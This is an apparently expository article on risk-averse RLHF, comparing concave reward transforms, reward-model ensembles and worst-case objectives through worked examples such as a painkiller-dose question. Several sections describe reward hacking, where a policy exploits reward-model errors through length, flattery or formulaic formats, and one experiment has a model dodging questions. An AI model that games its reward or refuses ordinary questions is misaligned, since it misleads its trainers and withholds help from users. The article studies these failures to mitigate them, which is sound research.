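# Risk aversion over output variability and over reward-model uncertainty

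## Background: reward scores and two reasons to be cautious about them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method for training a language model to give the kind of answers people want. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, called the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any response a numerical score. Further training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model being trained is the policy, which here means a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

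A high average score can mislead in two ways. The policy may occasionally answer terribly, or the scores may be wrong. Developers can design training to guard against either problem, and both approaches are often called risk aversion, although they work on different quantities.

### From comparisons to scores

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual procedure. A language model that has already learned from good example answers produces two responses to the same prompt, and a human labeller picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, links these choices to hidden scores:

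$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the scores are equal, each response wins half the time. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance of winning, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. The score is meant to estimate the true reward, which is how good a response is by the standard the labellers were supposed to apply.

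Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding five points to the score of every response to one prompt changes no prediction, so a score of 2.3 means nothing by itself. Rafailov and colleagues show that such a shift doesn't change the best policy either, so it is harmless in ordinary training. But it matters when someone combines raw scores from several reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the lowest or median score is meaningless if each model's scores are shifted by a different constant. They therefore add a small penalty when training the reward models, which pulls the scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. The constant also matters for any method that applies a nonlinear function to the scores, because it changes where on the curve they fall.

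Reward models have become good at telling better responses from worse. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that the top ones agree with annotated preferences 94% of the time on the benchmark RewardBench and 84% on its successor. The paper also argues that reward models are oversensitive, meaning that they give different scores to equally good responses.

### Training a policy on the scores

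The next step maximises the average score, minus a charge for moving away from a fixed reference policy (normally the model as it stood before this step):

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

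This problem has an exact solution, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents as the standard account:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose people ask how much of a common painkiller they can take in a day. The reference policy gives a correct answer 99 times in 100 and a dangerously high dose once, and the dangerous answer scores three points lower. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy cuts the probability of the dangerous answer from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000. With $\beta = 0.5$, it falls to about 1 in 40,000. It never reaches zero, because $e^{r/\beta}$ is always positive.

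Best-of-N has a similar effect without training the policy. The system samples $N$ responses to a prompt, scores them, and returns the one with the highest score. Eisenstein and colleagues cite a bound on how far this can move the output from the original policy. The KL divergence is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 1.8 for $N = 16$. The drawback is that the system must generate $N$ responses for each one it returns.

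### Two spreads

The painkiller question shows the first kind of spread, output variability. A policy that gives the right dose 99 times out of 100 and a dangerous dose once has this spread even if the reward model scores both answers correctly.

The other spread, reward-model uncertainty, can appear in the scores of a single response. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) used ten reward models with the same training data and settings to score one short answer to the question of who created Superman. The scores varied widely. Because the response was the same each time, the variation reflects ignorance about its correct score.

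The Superman answer was not an isolated case. In the same work, ten scoring heads on one shared language model rated the preferred responses in four benchmark sets, and the variance across the ten averaged above 4, a standard deviation of roughly two points. Part of that variance could have come from the meaningless constant, so Banerjee and colleagues also compared the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, where any constant cancels. The ten heads still differed substantially. This check doesn't rule out that some heads merely use a wider scale than others, which would change the gaps without changing any ranking.

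Reward models do rank responses differently, though. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task, varying only the random seeds. The models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. For summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both the summarisation and dialogue tasks. Some of these disagreements were presumably near-ties, but near-ties alone wouldn't explain why reward models from other pretraining runs rated the chosen responses markedly lower than the model that chose them did.

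A reward model normally gives a fixed response a fixed score, which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) calls a "deterministic scalar". So output variability has to come from sampling responses or prompts. Scores measure this variability imperfectly, because the spread across prompts includes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, and the spread across responses includes any differences an oversensitive reward model assigns to answers of equal quality.

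### Aleatoric and epistemic

Statisticians describe this distinction as one between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give heads and tails even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would remove only their uncertainty about the word.

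Their test is whether more information would reduce the uncertainty. Applied here, it asks what more comparison data would do. More comparisons should bring equally credible reward models closer together on the Superman answer. They leave the painkiller policy's spread where it was: someone who knew the true reward of every possible answer still couldn't tell which one the next user will get. (Retraining can make the policy itself less variable, and that is why caution about output variability has a use. What is irreducible is the uncertainty about the next draw from a given policy.)

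Research on safe reinforcement learning makes a similar distinction. In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) reviewed 72 papers and separated "domain risk", where the same action can turn out better or worse by chance, from "exploration risk", which enough knowledge can remove. If a robot falls into a hole in a fully predictable room, that is exploration risk, because with experience the robot can avoid the hole every time.

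In this test, "more data" has to mean data of the right kind, as Young (2026) proves with a small construction in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. A hidden bit decides the label in region B, but all the training data come from region A, where the labels are coin flips unrelated to the bit. Even a million more samples from A reveal nothing about the label in B, but one sample from B reveals it. Reward models have a similar problem. Comparisons between ordinary responses may provide little information about the odd responses that a policy drifts towards in training, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that disagreement between reward models tends to grow as that training proceeds. Shrinking the second spread therefore requires comparisons that include such responses.

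A third spread, which often causes confusion, is disagreement among human labellers. Work on reward models often reserves the word "aleatoric" for this disagreement. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) uses the word for ambiguity in human data, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses it for variability in annotations. Neither usage refers to the policy's sampling. *RewardUQ* (2026) explains that under the Bradley-Terry formula, all the randomness is in the labeller's choice, and the score behind it is a fixed number, so any uncertainty about the score comes from lack of knowledge. Some newer reward models don't assume a fixed score. The one in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) produces a distribution of rewards for a single response, and that distribution more often has several peaks where human raters disagreed more.

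It is therefore safer to say which spread is meant than to call it "aleatoric" or "epistemic". *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two words with several incompatible meanings. The boundary between them also depends on what one chooses to model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that even a coin toss becomes a matter of knowledge rather than chance for someone who knows the coin's exact physical state.

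### Why a concave function expresses caution

An increasing function is concave if its slope falls as its input rises, so a ten-point drop in the input lowers the output more than a ten-point rise increases it. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) follows the usual convention from economics, in which maximising the average of a concave function of the reward is risk-averse and maximising the average of a convex function is risk-seeking.

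The reason is Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a concave function is never more than the function of the average. Take the square root, and a policy that scores 0 half the time and 100 the other half:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{0} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{100} = 5 \;<\; \sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$$

A policy that always scores 50 has the same average but ranks higher. The gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed score of 25, since $\sqrt{25} = 5$. Reward scores can be negative, so practical methods replace the square root with functions that accept any number, such as the log-sigmoid, but the arithmetic works the same way.

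Jensen's inequality holds for any spread of numbers, whatever produced it. The 0 and the 100 could be the scores of two responses from one policy, or two reward models' scores for the same response.

### Two ways for training to fail

A rare harmful output is a response that has a low true reward and that the policy seldom produces. It can occur even when the reward model makes no mistake. In the painkiller example with $\beta = 1$, the scores were correct and the policy was optimal for its objective, yet the dangerous dose still came up about once in 2,000 answers. A three-point drop at that frequency lowers the average score by only 0.0015 points, but a service that answers the question a million times would give out the dangerous dose about 500 times.

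Reward hacking means gaining a high score by exploiting errors in the reward model, without being better. It can happen without intent, because selecting for high scores also selects for scores that are too high. If 16 responses are equally good and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, best-of-16 returns a response whose score is too high by 1.77 standard deviations on average, though it is no better than the others. Systematic errors do more damage, since training can exploit them on every prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues found that training for factual accuracy made summaries too short, training for overall quality made them too wordy, and training assistants for helpfulness made them overuse formulaic answer formats. Hahami and colleagues list flattery of the user and length among the known forms of reward hacking.

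The KL penalty limits reward hacking by keeping the policy close to the reference, but it does not correct wrong scores. Suppose the reward model overrates the dangerous painkiller answer by five points, so that it scores two points above the correct one instead of three below. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the dangerous dose about 7% of the time, up from 1% before training. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5, which made the dangerous answer much rarer when the scores were right, raises the figure to about 36%. The recorded scores would not reveal the problem, because the reward model rates the dangerous dose as the better answer.

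## Two objectives that place the caution differently

A concave function makes training cautious about the spread in its inputs. The kind of caution therefore depends on what developers average before they apply the function and what they average afterwards. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis defined two versions of the objective for an agent that doesn't know how its environment works but assigns probabilities to several candidate models of it. The agent's return, the total reward from one episode, is uncertain because the environment may be random and because the agent doesn't know which model is right.

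$$J_{\text{outcome}}(\pi) = \int \mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}\big[U(R)\big]\, d\xi(\mu) \qquad\qquad J_{\text{model}}(\pi) = \int U\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}[R]\big)\, d\xi(\mu)$$

Here $R$ is the return, $U$ is an increasing function, $\mu$ is a candidate model with probability $\xi(\mu)$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the average over the possible outcomes of policy $\pi$ if $\mu$ is correct. The outcome-level objective applies $U$ to each possible return, then averages over outcomes and models together. The model-level objective takes the expected return under each model, which averages out luck, and applies $U$ only to those expected returns. If a policy wins or loses on a coin flip, with the same stakes under every model, the model-level objective does not penalize the gamble.

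(The 2019 preprint first prints the model-level formula with an average over models already inside $U$. Read literally, that would leave $U$ a single number to act on, and an increasing function of one number can't change which policy has the highest number. The preprint's later equations have the form above, as does the 2020 conference version by Eriksson and Dimitrakakis.)

For $U$ they use an exponential curve. With a caution setting $\eta > 0$, maximising the model-level objective is then the same as maximising

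$$-\frac{1}{\eta} \log \int e^{-\eta\, \mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}[R]}\, d\xi(\mu)$$

(They write $\beta$ for $-\eta$, but $\beta$ already stands for the strength of the KL penalty here.) Economists call this formula the entropic risk measure. In *RASR*, Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022) state that it approaches the plain average as the caution setting goes to zero, and the minimum as the setting grows without limit. Maximising the expected return under the worst model is therefore the most cautious form of the model-level objective.

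The 2020 version tests model-level caution on small simulated problems. In one, the agent has to decide when to stop, and the outcome is partly random. When there was a single task to learn, the agent with model-level caution behaved much like one with no caution, while an agent cautious about random returns behaved differently. In another problem, the agent moves along a chain of states and can slip back to the start. When the agent began each episode without knowing which version of the chain it was in, only the model-level method found a good cautious policy. These problems are much smaller than language-model training, but the results fit the formula, since model-level caution should fade once the agent knows its environment.

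### Prompts, responses and reward models

Applying these objectives to language models changes what is uncertain. A language model writes a response one piece of text at a time, and each piece appears exactly as chosen, so the environment adds no randomness. Hahami and colleagues make this point when they identify the reward as the uncertain quantity in RLHF. The candidate environment models therefore become candidate reward models, and the return becomes the score $r_i(x,y)$ that reward model $i$ gives to response $y$ on prompt $x$. The remaining randomness is in which prompt arrives and which response the policy samples.

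With $K$ equally credible reward models, the two objectives are

$$J_{\text{outcome}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[U(r_i(x,y))\big] \qquad J_{\text{model}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} U\big(\mathbb{E}_{x,y}[r_i(x,y)]\big)$$

The KL penalty would be subtracted from each in the same way, and the rest of this section leaves it out.

If $U$ is a straight line, $U(z) = az + b$ with $a > 0$, the two objectives are the same. The average of $az + b$ is $a$ times the average of $z$, plus $b$, so it makes no difference whether the developers average before or after applying $U$. Both objectives equal $a$ times the overall mean score, plus $b$, so training on either one is equivalent to training on the mean of the reward models.

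### Averaging utilities or averaging scores

When there are several reward models, the outcome-level objective is sensitive to disagreement between them as well as to the randomness within each one. Both versions of Eriksson and Dimitrakakis's paper describe it as sensitive only to the randomness within each model, which is true when there is one known model. If a policy always gives the same response, and the reward models score that response differently, each model's score is still fixed, so $\mathbb{E}[U(r_i)] = U(\mathbb{E}[r_i])$ for every $i$. The two objectives are therefore equal, and the outcome-level one is exactly as cautious about the disagreement as the model-level one.

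Later work on reinforcement learning treats this double sensitivity as an advantage. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an automated taxi that doesn't know the day's traffic and may hit a run of red lights. Either or both can cause a disastrous journey, and the passenger doesn't care which. They maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of returns, over outcomes pooled from all the candidate models. They prove that this CVaR equals the expected return against an adversary who can raise the probability of bad models and of bad outcomes within a model, subject to a single limit that covers both changes.

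The same group's *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) gives an example with normal distributions. If outcomes within each model have standard deviation $\sigma_A$, and the models' means have standard deviation $\sigma_E$, the pooled outcomes have variance $\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2$. A risk measure applied only to the pooled outcomes penalises the total variance, whichever source it came from.

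The relation is exact for the exponential curve. Hau and colleagues show that the entropic risk of the pooled returns equals the result of taking entropic risk within each model and then across models, with the same caution setting both times. An outcome-level objective with this $U$ is therefore a model-level objective that also applies caution within each model. *SENTINEL* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2021) allows a different risk measure at each level.

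All of this depends on applying $U$ to each model's score separately. Developers with several reward models may instead average the scores for each response first, then apply $U$ to the result:

$$J_{\text{mean score}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[U\Big(\tfrac{1}{K}\textstyle\sum_i r_i(x,y)\Big)\Big]$$

This version ignores the disagreement completely. Scores of 8 and −1 enter as 3.5, just as two scores of 3.5 would.

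People who know the older literature can easily make this mistake, because averaging environment models preserves the spread in predicted returns, while averaging reward scores removes it. If one environment model predicts a return of 8 and the other predicts −1, the averaged environment gives 8 half the time and −1 half the time. Hau and colleagues prove that, with the exponential curve, planning in such an averaged environment preserves all the caution about model uncertainty, provided the uncertain model is drawn afresh at each step.

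### Three policies and two reward models

Suppose there is one prompt, two equally credible reward models, and three policies to choose from. The numbers are invented for illustration.

- Policy A gives a good answer nine times in ten and a terrible one otherwise. Both models score the good answer 4 and the terrible one −6.
- Policy B always gives the same answer. One model scores it 8 and the other scores it −1.
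- Policy C always gives an answer that both models score 2.5.

All scores are relative to a reference response, which scores zero under both models. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, C's answer would beat the reference 92% of the time, and A's terrible answer would beat it about once in 400 times. B's answer would be nearly certain to win under one model and have a 27% chance under the other.

Raw scores contain an arbitrary constant, so a shared zero is essential here. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the score of a reference response before applying a nonlinear transformation. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) maximises the expected score under the worst-case reward model, measuring each model's score relative to the reference policy's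 score under the same model. Without such a step, adding ten points to every score from the model that gives B a low score would give B the best worst-case score of the three.

Here $U$ is the log-sigmoid that Wang and colleagues use, $\log \sigma(z)$, which is nearly a straight line for low scores and flattens out just below zero for high scores. The table gives each policy's value under six rules.

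| What training maximises | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | B |
| Log-sigmoid of the two models' average score | −0.62 | −0.03 | −0.08 | B |
| Worst model's expected score | 3.0 | −1 | 2.5 | A |
| Model-level objective with log-sigmoid | −0.05 | −0.66 | −0.08 | A |
| Outcome-level objective with log-sigmoid | −0.62 | −0.66 | −0.08 | C |
| Worst model's expected log-sigmoid | −0.62 | −1.31 | −0.08 | C |

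A neutral trainer picks B, which has the highest average. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) warn that if one reward model overrates a response, averaging doesn't stop the policy from exploiting the error, even when the other models are accurate.

Applying the curve to the average score doesn't help. A's value falls sharply because its terrible answer contributes $0.1 \times (-6.00)$, and its good answers are on the flat part of the curve, where they add too little to make up for that. B loses almost nothing, since its only input to the curve is 3.5. With this rule, B would stay ahead of C until the lower of B's two scores fell to −3.

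Taking the worst model's expected score rules out B, because its −1 now counts in full. But it ranks A first, because A's expected score is $0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times (-6) = 3.0$ under both models, and this average hides the terrible answer. Even if the terrible answer scored −10, A's expected score would be 2.6, still higher than C's. Hau and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier work that was cautious about the model but neutral about chance.

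The extreme rule isn't needed to get this result. With the exponential curve, the model-level objective switches from B to A once $\eta$ passes about 0.05. The log-sigmoid version of that objective also ranks A first, although the same curve ranked B first when applied to the average score. The rankings differ because the curve enters the calculation at a different point.

C ranks first only when the rule penalizes both spreads. The rule in the last row applies the log-sigmoid to each response's reward, averages the results under each reward model, and keeps the lower average. The outcome-level objective penalizes both spreads without taking a minimum, because it applies the log-sigmoid to each response under each model. Pooled CVaR also ranks C first, since the worst tenth of outcomes averages −6 for A, −1 for B and 2.5 for C.

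Methods for training language models often take the minimum at a different point than Fisch and colleagues do. Coste and colleagues take the lowest score for each response separately, whereas the worst-model rule in the table picks one model for the whole policy. The two give identical numbers in this example because the models disagree only about B, and B has only one response. They can differ when a policy's responses vary. Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often, and one reward model scores them 6 and 0 while the other scores them 0 and 6. The policy's average score is 3 under each model, so its worst-model score is 3. The minimum for each response is 0. Taking the minimum for each response is therefore stricter, because the lowest score can come from a different model each time.

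### What A and B stand for

Policy A produces a rare harmful output, like the occasional dangerous dose in the painkiller example. Policy B may be a reward hack. One of its two scores must be badly wrong, and if it is the 8, training towards B means training towards an error. The concave transform alone accepts B, while pessimism alone accepts A.

B's −1 might be the mistake, in which case B is the best policy by a wide margin and the cautious trainer has rejected it. Choosing C also means giving up half a point of average score compared with A, and a full point compared with B.

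Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, use a toy problem built around the same danger as B. Of the three options, the one with the lowest true reward has the highest and least certain estimated score. They drew 1,000 sets of noisy scores and trained a policy on each. The policy had a 39% chance of doing worse than picking options at random when training ignored the uncertainty, compared with 0.15% when training took the variances into account.

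Real reward models seldom disagree as much as the two do over B. When Banerjee and colleagues compared ten of them on a 20-point scale, the variance in the gap between preferred and rejected answers averaged 2.37 on chat questions and 0.09 on reasoning questions. The variance in the gap between B and the reference response is about 20. But the figures from the ten models come from benchmark answers, and disagreement tends to grow as a policy trains.

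## Concave transforms of each response's score

Training with a concave transform replaces the reward model's score $r$ for each response with $f(r)$, where $f$ is a fixed, increasing, concave function, and then maximises the average of $f(r)$ minus the KL penalty as usual. The optimal policy has the same form as in ordinary training, but it weights each response's reference probability by $e^{f(r)/\beta}$ instead of $e^{r/\beta}$.

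For two responses to the same prompt, with scores $r_1$ and $r_0$, training multiplies the reference policy's odds of the first against the second by $e^{(f(r_1) - f(r_0))/\beta}$. A one-point lead therefore shifts the odds a lot where $f$ is steep and very little where it is flat.

An increasing concave transform has no effect on best-of-$N$ with a single reward model, because it never changes which of the $N$ responses to a prompt scores highest.

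### Deriving the log-sigmoid

Wang and colleagues start from a goal and work back to the curve. Suppose every response is either good or not, and the aim is to sample as the reference policy would, but only from the good responses. By Bayes' rule, this target policy weights each response's reference probability by the probability that the response is good. An exponent controls how hard the policy leans towards good responses:

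$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(\text{good} \mid x, y)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is the distribution you get by sampling responses from the reference policy and keeping those that pass a labeller's check. With $\beta = 0.5$, each response has to pass two independent checks.

The target and the optimal policy above are the same if $f(r)/\beta = \log P(\text{good})/\beta$, so the right function is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good. That leaves the meaning of "good". Wang and colleagues count a response as good if a labeller would prefer it to a chosen reference response, which is one particular answer to the same prompt and serves as a pass mark. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of that preference as $\sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference response's score. The transformed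 score is therefore

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

The derivation extends to separate reward models for different qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. If the judgements are independent given the response, the sum of the two log-sigmoids is the log-probability that the response passes on both. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference 90% of the time on each quality with one that manages 45% and 99%. Both responses have the same total raw score, but after the transform, training with $\beta = 1$ favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. With two scores, the transform can also change which response best-of-N selects, because it changes how the scores trade off.

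### Choosing the reference response

Without the subtraction, the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores would keep $\sigma(r)$ from being the probability of anything. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, list two usual ways to fix the constant: make the scores sum to zero, or set one item's score to zero. Subtracting $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ does the second, separately for each prompt. (A reward model trained on individual good-or-bad labels has no such constant, and Wang and colleagues apply the log-sigmoid to its scores directly.)

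The subtraction is a constant shift, so it matters only when combined with the concave transform. In Wang and colleagues' tests on helpfulness, neither step improved training on its own.

They look for a reference that is good, achievable by the model, and scored in a range where the reward model's predictions are meaningful. For harmlessness, they use variations of "I can't answer that". No stock answer is helpful, so for helpfulness they sample 64 responses per prompt from the starting policy and estimate the 85th percentile of the scores. They also train two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of a prompt's scores. If the scores are normally distributed, the 85th percentile is about one standard deviation above the mean.

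In the painkiller question, the effect of the log-sigmoid depends heavily on the choice of reference response. The dangerous answer scores three points below the correct one, and with $\beta = 1$, training on raw scores reduces its frequency from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,000. If the correct answer is the reference, the log-sigmoid reduces it to only about 1 in 1,000. If the reference scores five points below the correct answer, both answers count as good, and the dangerous answer's frequency falls only to about 1 in 113. A reference far above both answers gives almost the same result as raw scores.

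At a fixed $\beta$, the log-sigmoid never pushes down a bad answer harder than raw scores do. The slope of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(-z)$, the probability that the response would lose to the reference, so it is always below one. The transform changes how much weight training gives to bad answers relative to good ones.

### The flat top and the steep bottom

Wang and colleagues illustrate the top of the curve with two excellent responses, which beat the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. Their raw scores exceed the reference's by $\log(0.99/0.01) \approx 4.60$ and $\log(0.999/0.001) \approx 6.91$. With $\beta = 1$, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the better response by $e^{2.31}$, or about 10. After the transform, the factor is $0.999/0.99 \approx 1.01$. A person would hardly notice the difference between the responses, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned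 reward model can reliably rank them.

For two poor responses that beat the reference with probability 0.001 and 0.01, both the raw score and the log-sigmoid favour the second by a factor of about 10. The transform therefore removes the incentive to raise the score further only for responses that already score well.

The flat top leaves more of the permitted divergence for fixing bad answers. Suppose the model that answers the painkiller question also writes birthday poems, half of them plain and half ornate. The plain poems score five points above their reference response and the ornate ones eight. Training on raw scores with $\beta = 1$ makes 95% of the poems ornate and gives a total KL divergence of 0.51 across the two prompts, nearly all of it from the poems. Training on the log-sigmoid with $\beta = 0.25$ leaves the poems almost evenly split, cuts the frequency of the dangerous dose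 to about 1 in 1.2 million, and gives a total divergence of 0.01. Wang and colleagues likewise used a weaker penalty with transformed scores to reach the same divergence as with raw ones.

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, give each end of the curve its own setting. Their design follows the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe a good that is precious when scarce and adds little when plentiful. With the settings they chose, the function is

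$$f(r) = \begin{cases} \log(r - \tau + 1) & \text{if } r > \tau \\ a\,(r - \tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau \end{cases}$$

where $\tau = 0$ is the threshold for an acceptable score and $a = 2$ is the slope below it. A third parameter, which controls how quickly the upper part flattens, has the value that produces a logarithm. Unlike the log-sigmoid, this curve makes a point lost below the threshold cost twice as much as it does on raw scores. Its top is less flat, though: a rise from 5 to 10 still adds 0.61, about 90 times as much as with the log-sigmoid.

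They applied the function only to a harmlessness score and changed one end at a time. Restoring the ordinary slope at the bottom hurt helpfulness badly because the model dodged questions, while straightening the top changed little. The experiment covered only one small model and one pair of reward models, but it suggests that the two ends are worth tuning separately.

### Sigmoid and log-sigmoid

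The plain sigmoid is also a common transform, but its shape differs from the log-sigmoid's at low scores. If $p$ is the probability that a response beats the reference, the raw lead is $\log(p/(1-p))$, the log-sigmoid is $\log p$, and the sigmoid is $p$.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, study training on any increasing function of such probabilities. They object that raw scores reward a small gain near certainty as much as a large gain near 50%. For example, going from 0.99 to 0.999 is worth the same as going from 0.50 to 0.91. They also show that if labellers always prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry formula requires an infinite gap in score, and the optimal policy never produces the rejected response, however strong the KL penalty. With few comparisons, one response can win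 every time by chance. If a response with a true win rate of 80% is compared three times, it has about an even chance of winning all three. Training on $p$ avoids the problem because $p$ is always between 0 and 1.

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use $\sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$, averaged over several responses sampled from the reference policy, mostly to keep training stable. Very large rewards make it hard to train the critic, a network that learns to predict future reward. They also found high scores more prone to reward hacking than low ones. The sigmoid is steepest at zero, where the policy starts, and flattens as the policy improves.

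Fu and colleagues treat the log-sigmoid and the sigmoid as two forms of reward shaping, a general term for altering the reward used in training. The table shows how much each increases as a response's lead over the reference grows.

| Rise in lead over the reference | Raw score | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to −2 | 8 | 7.9 | 0.12 |
| −2 to 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.76 |
| 2 to 5 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
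| 5 to 10 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The sigmoid and log-sigmoid are nearly interchangeable above the reference, where either one removes the gain from extreme scores, but they differ greatly below it. Improving a terrible answer from −10 to −2 raises the sigmoid about as much as improving a good answer from 2 to 5, whereas the first improvement raises the log-sigmoid about 65 times as much as the second.

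The sigmoid is risk-seeking below the reference, because its slope rises with the score there. A policy that scores −10 half the time and −2 the other half has an average sigmoid of 0.060, while one that always scores −6 has a sigmoid of 0.002, so training favors the more variable policy. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, describe the same property in a training method based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses. They apply the sigmoid to a reward computed from the policy's own probabilities, and note that a steeper sigmoid is more risk-averse about gains and more risk-seeking about losses.

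A small $\beta$, such as the 0.005 that Fu and colleagues use, can still make bad answers very rare under a sigmoid, but it doesn't change the relative size of the incentives. Raising an answer's score from −30 to −3 is worth about a tenth as much as raising it from −3 to 0 under the sigmoid, and about eleven times as much under the log-sigmoid.

Under the log-sigmoid, the steady policy scores only slightly higher than the gamble above (−6.00 against −6.06). The function is concave everywhere, but nearly all of its curvature is within a few points of the reference. Far below the reference, it is almost a straight line with slope one, so training barely favors a reliably bad policy over one with the same average score that alternates between bad and terrible. The exponential curve of Eriksson and Dimitrakakis keeps getting steeper as scores fall, so training with it remains risk-averse at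 low scores.

### Dependence on zero and scale

A poor choice of zero changes how cautious the training is. Maura-Rivero and colleagues use one threshold per reward model for all prompts, so if a prompt's scores are all shifted up by 5, even poor answers to it can fall on the flat part of the curve. The sum-to-zero penalty of Eisenstein and colleagues would reduce this problem, but zero still wouldn't mark acceptable quality, because both responses in a pair may be bad.

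The unit of the scores is less arbitrary than their zero point, but it depends on an assumption. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a more general model, partly by assuming that the random noise in comparisons has a scale of exactly one. A point of score therefore measures quality relative to the labellers' inconsistency. The same two answers are three points apart if careful labellers pick the better one 95% of the time, but only one point apart if hurried labellers pick it 73% of the time.

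In ordinary training, doubling every score is equivalent to halving $\beta$. With a concave transform, doubling the scores also makes the curve bend more sharply. If the scores are on a very large scale, the log-sigmoid rises in a nearly straight line up to the reference and is nearly flat above it. If they are on a very small scale, they cover so little of the curve that it is nearly straight and adds almost no risk aversion.

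The curve's shape at low scores comes from the Bradley-Terry assumption. Fang and colleagues cover alternatives, including the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which replaces the sigmoid with a normal distribution. If Wang and colleagues' derivation used that model, the transformed score would fall roughly with the square of the distance below the reference, so the curve would keep getting steeper. Telling which shape is right would take many pairs with a very lopsided true preference, and ordinary comparison data contain few of them.

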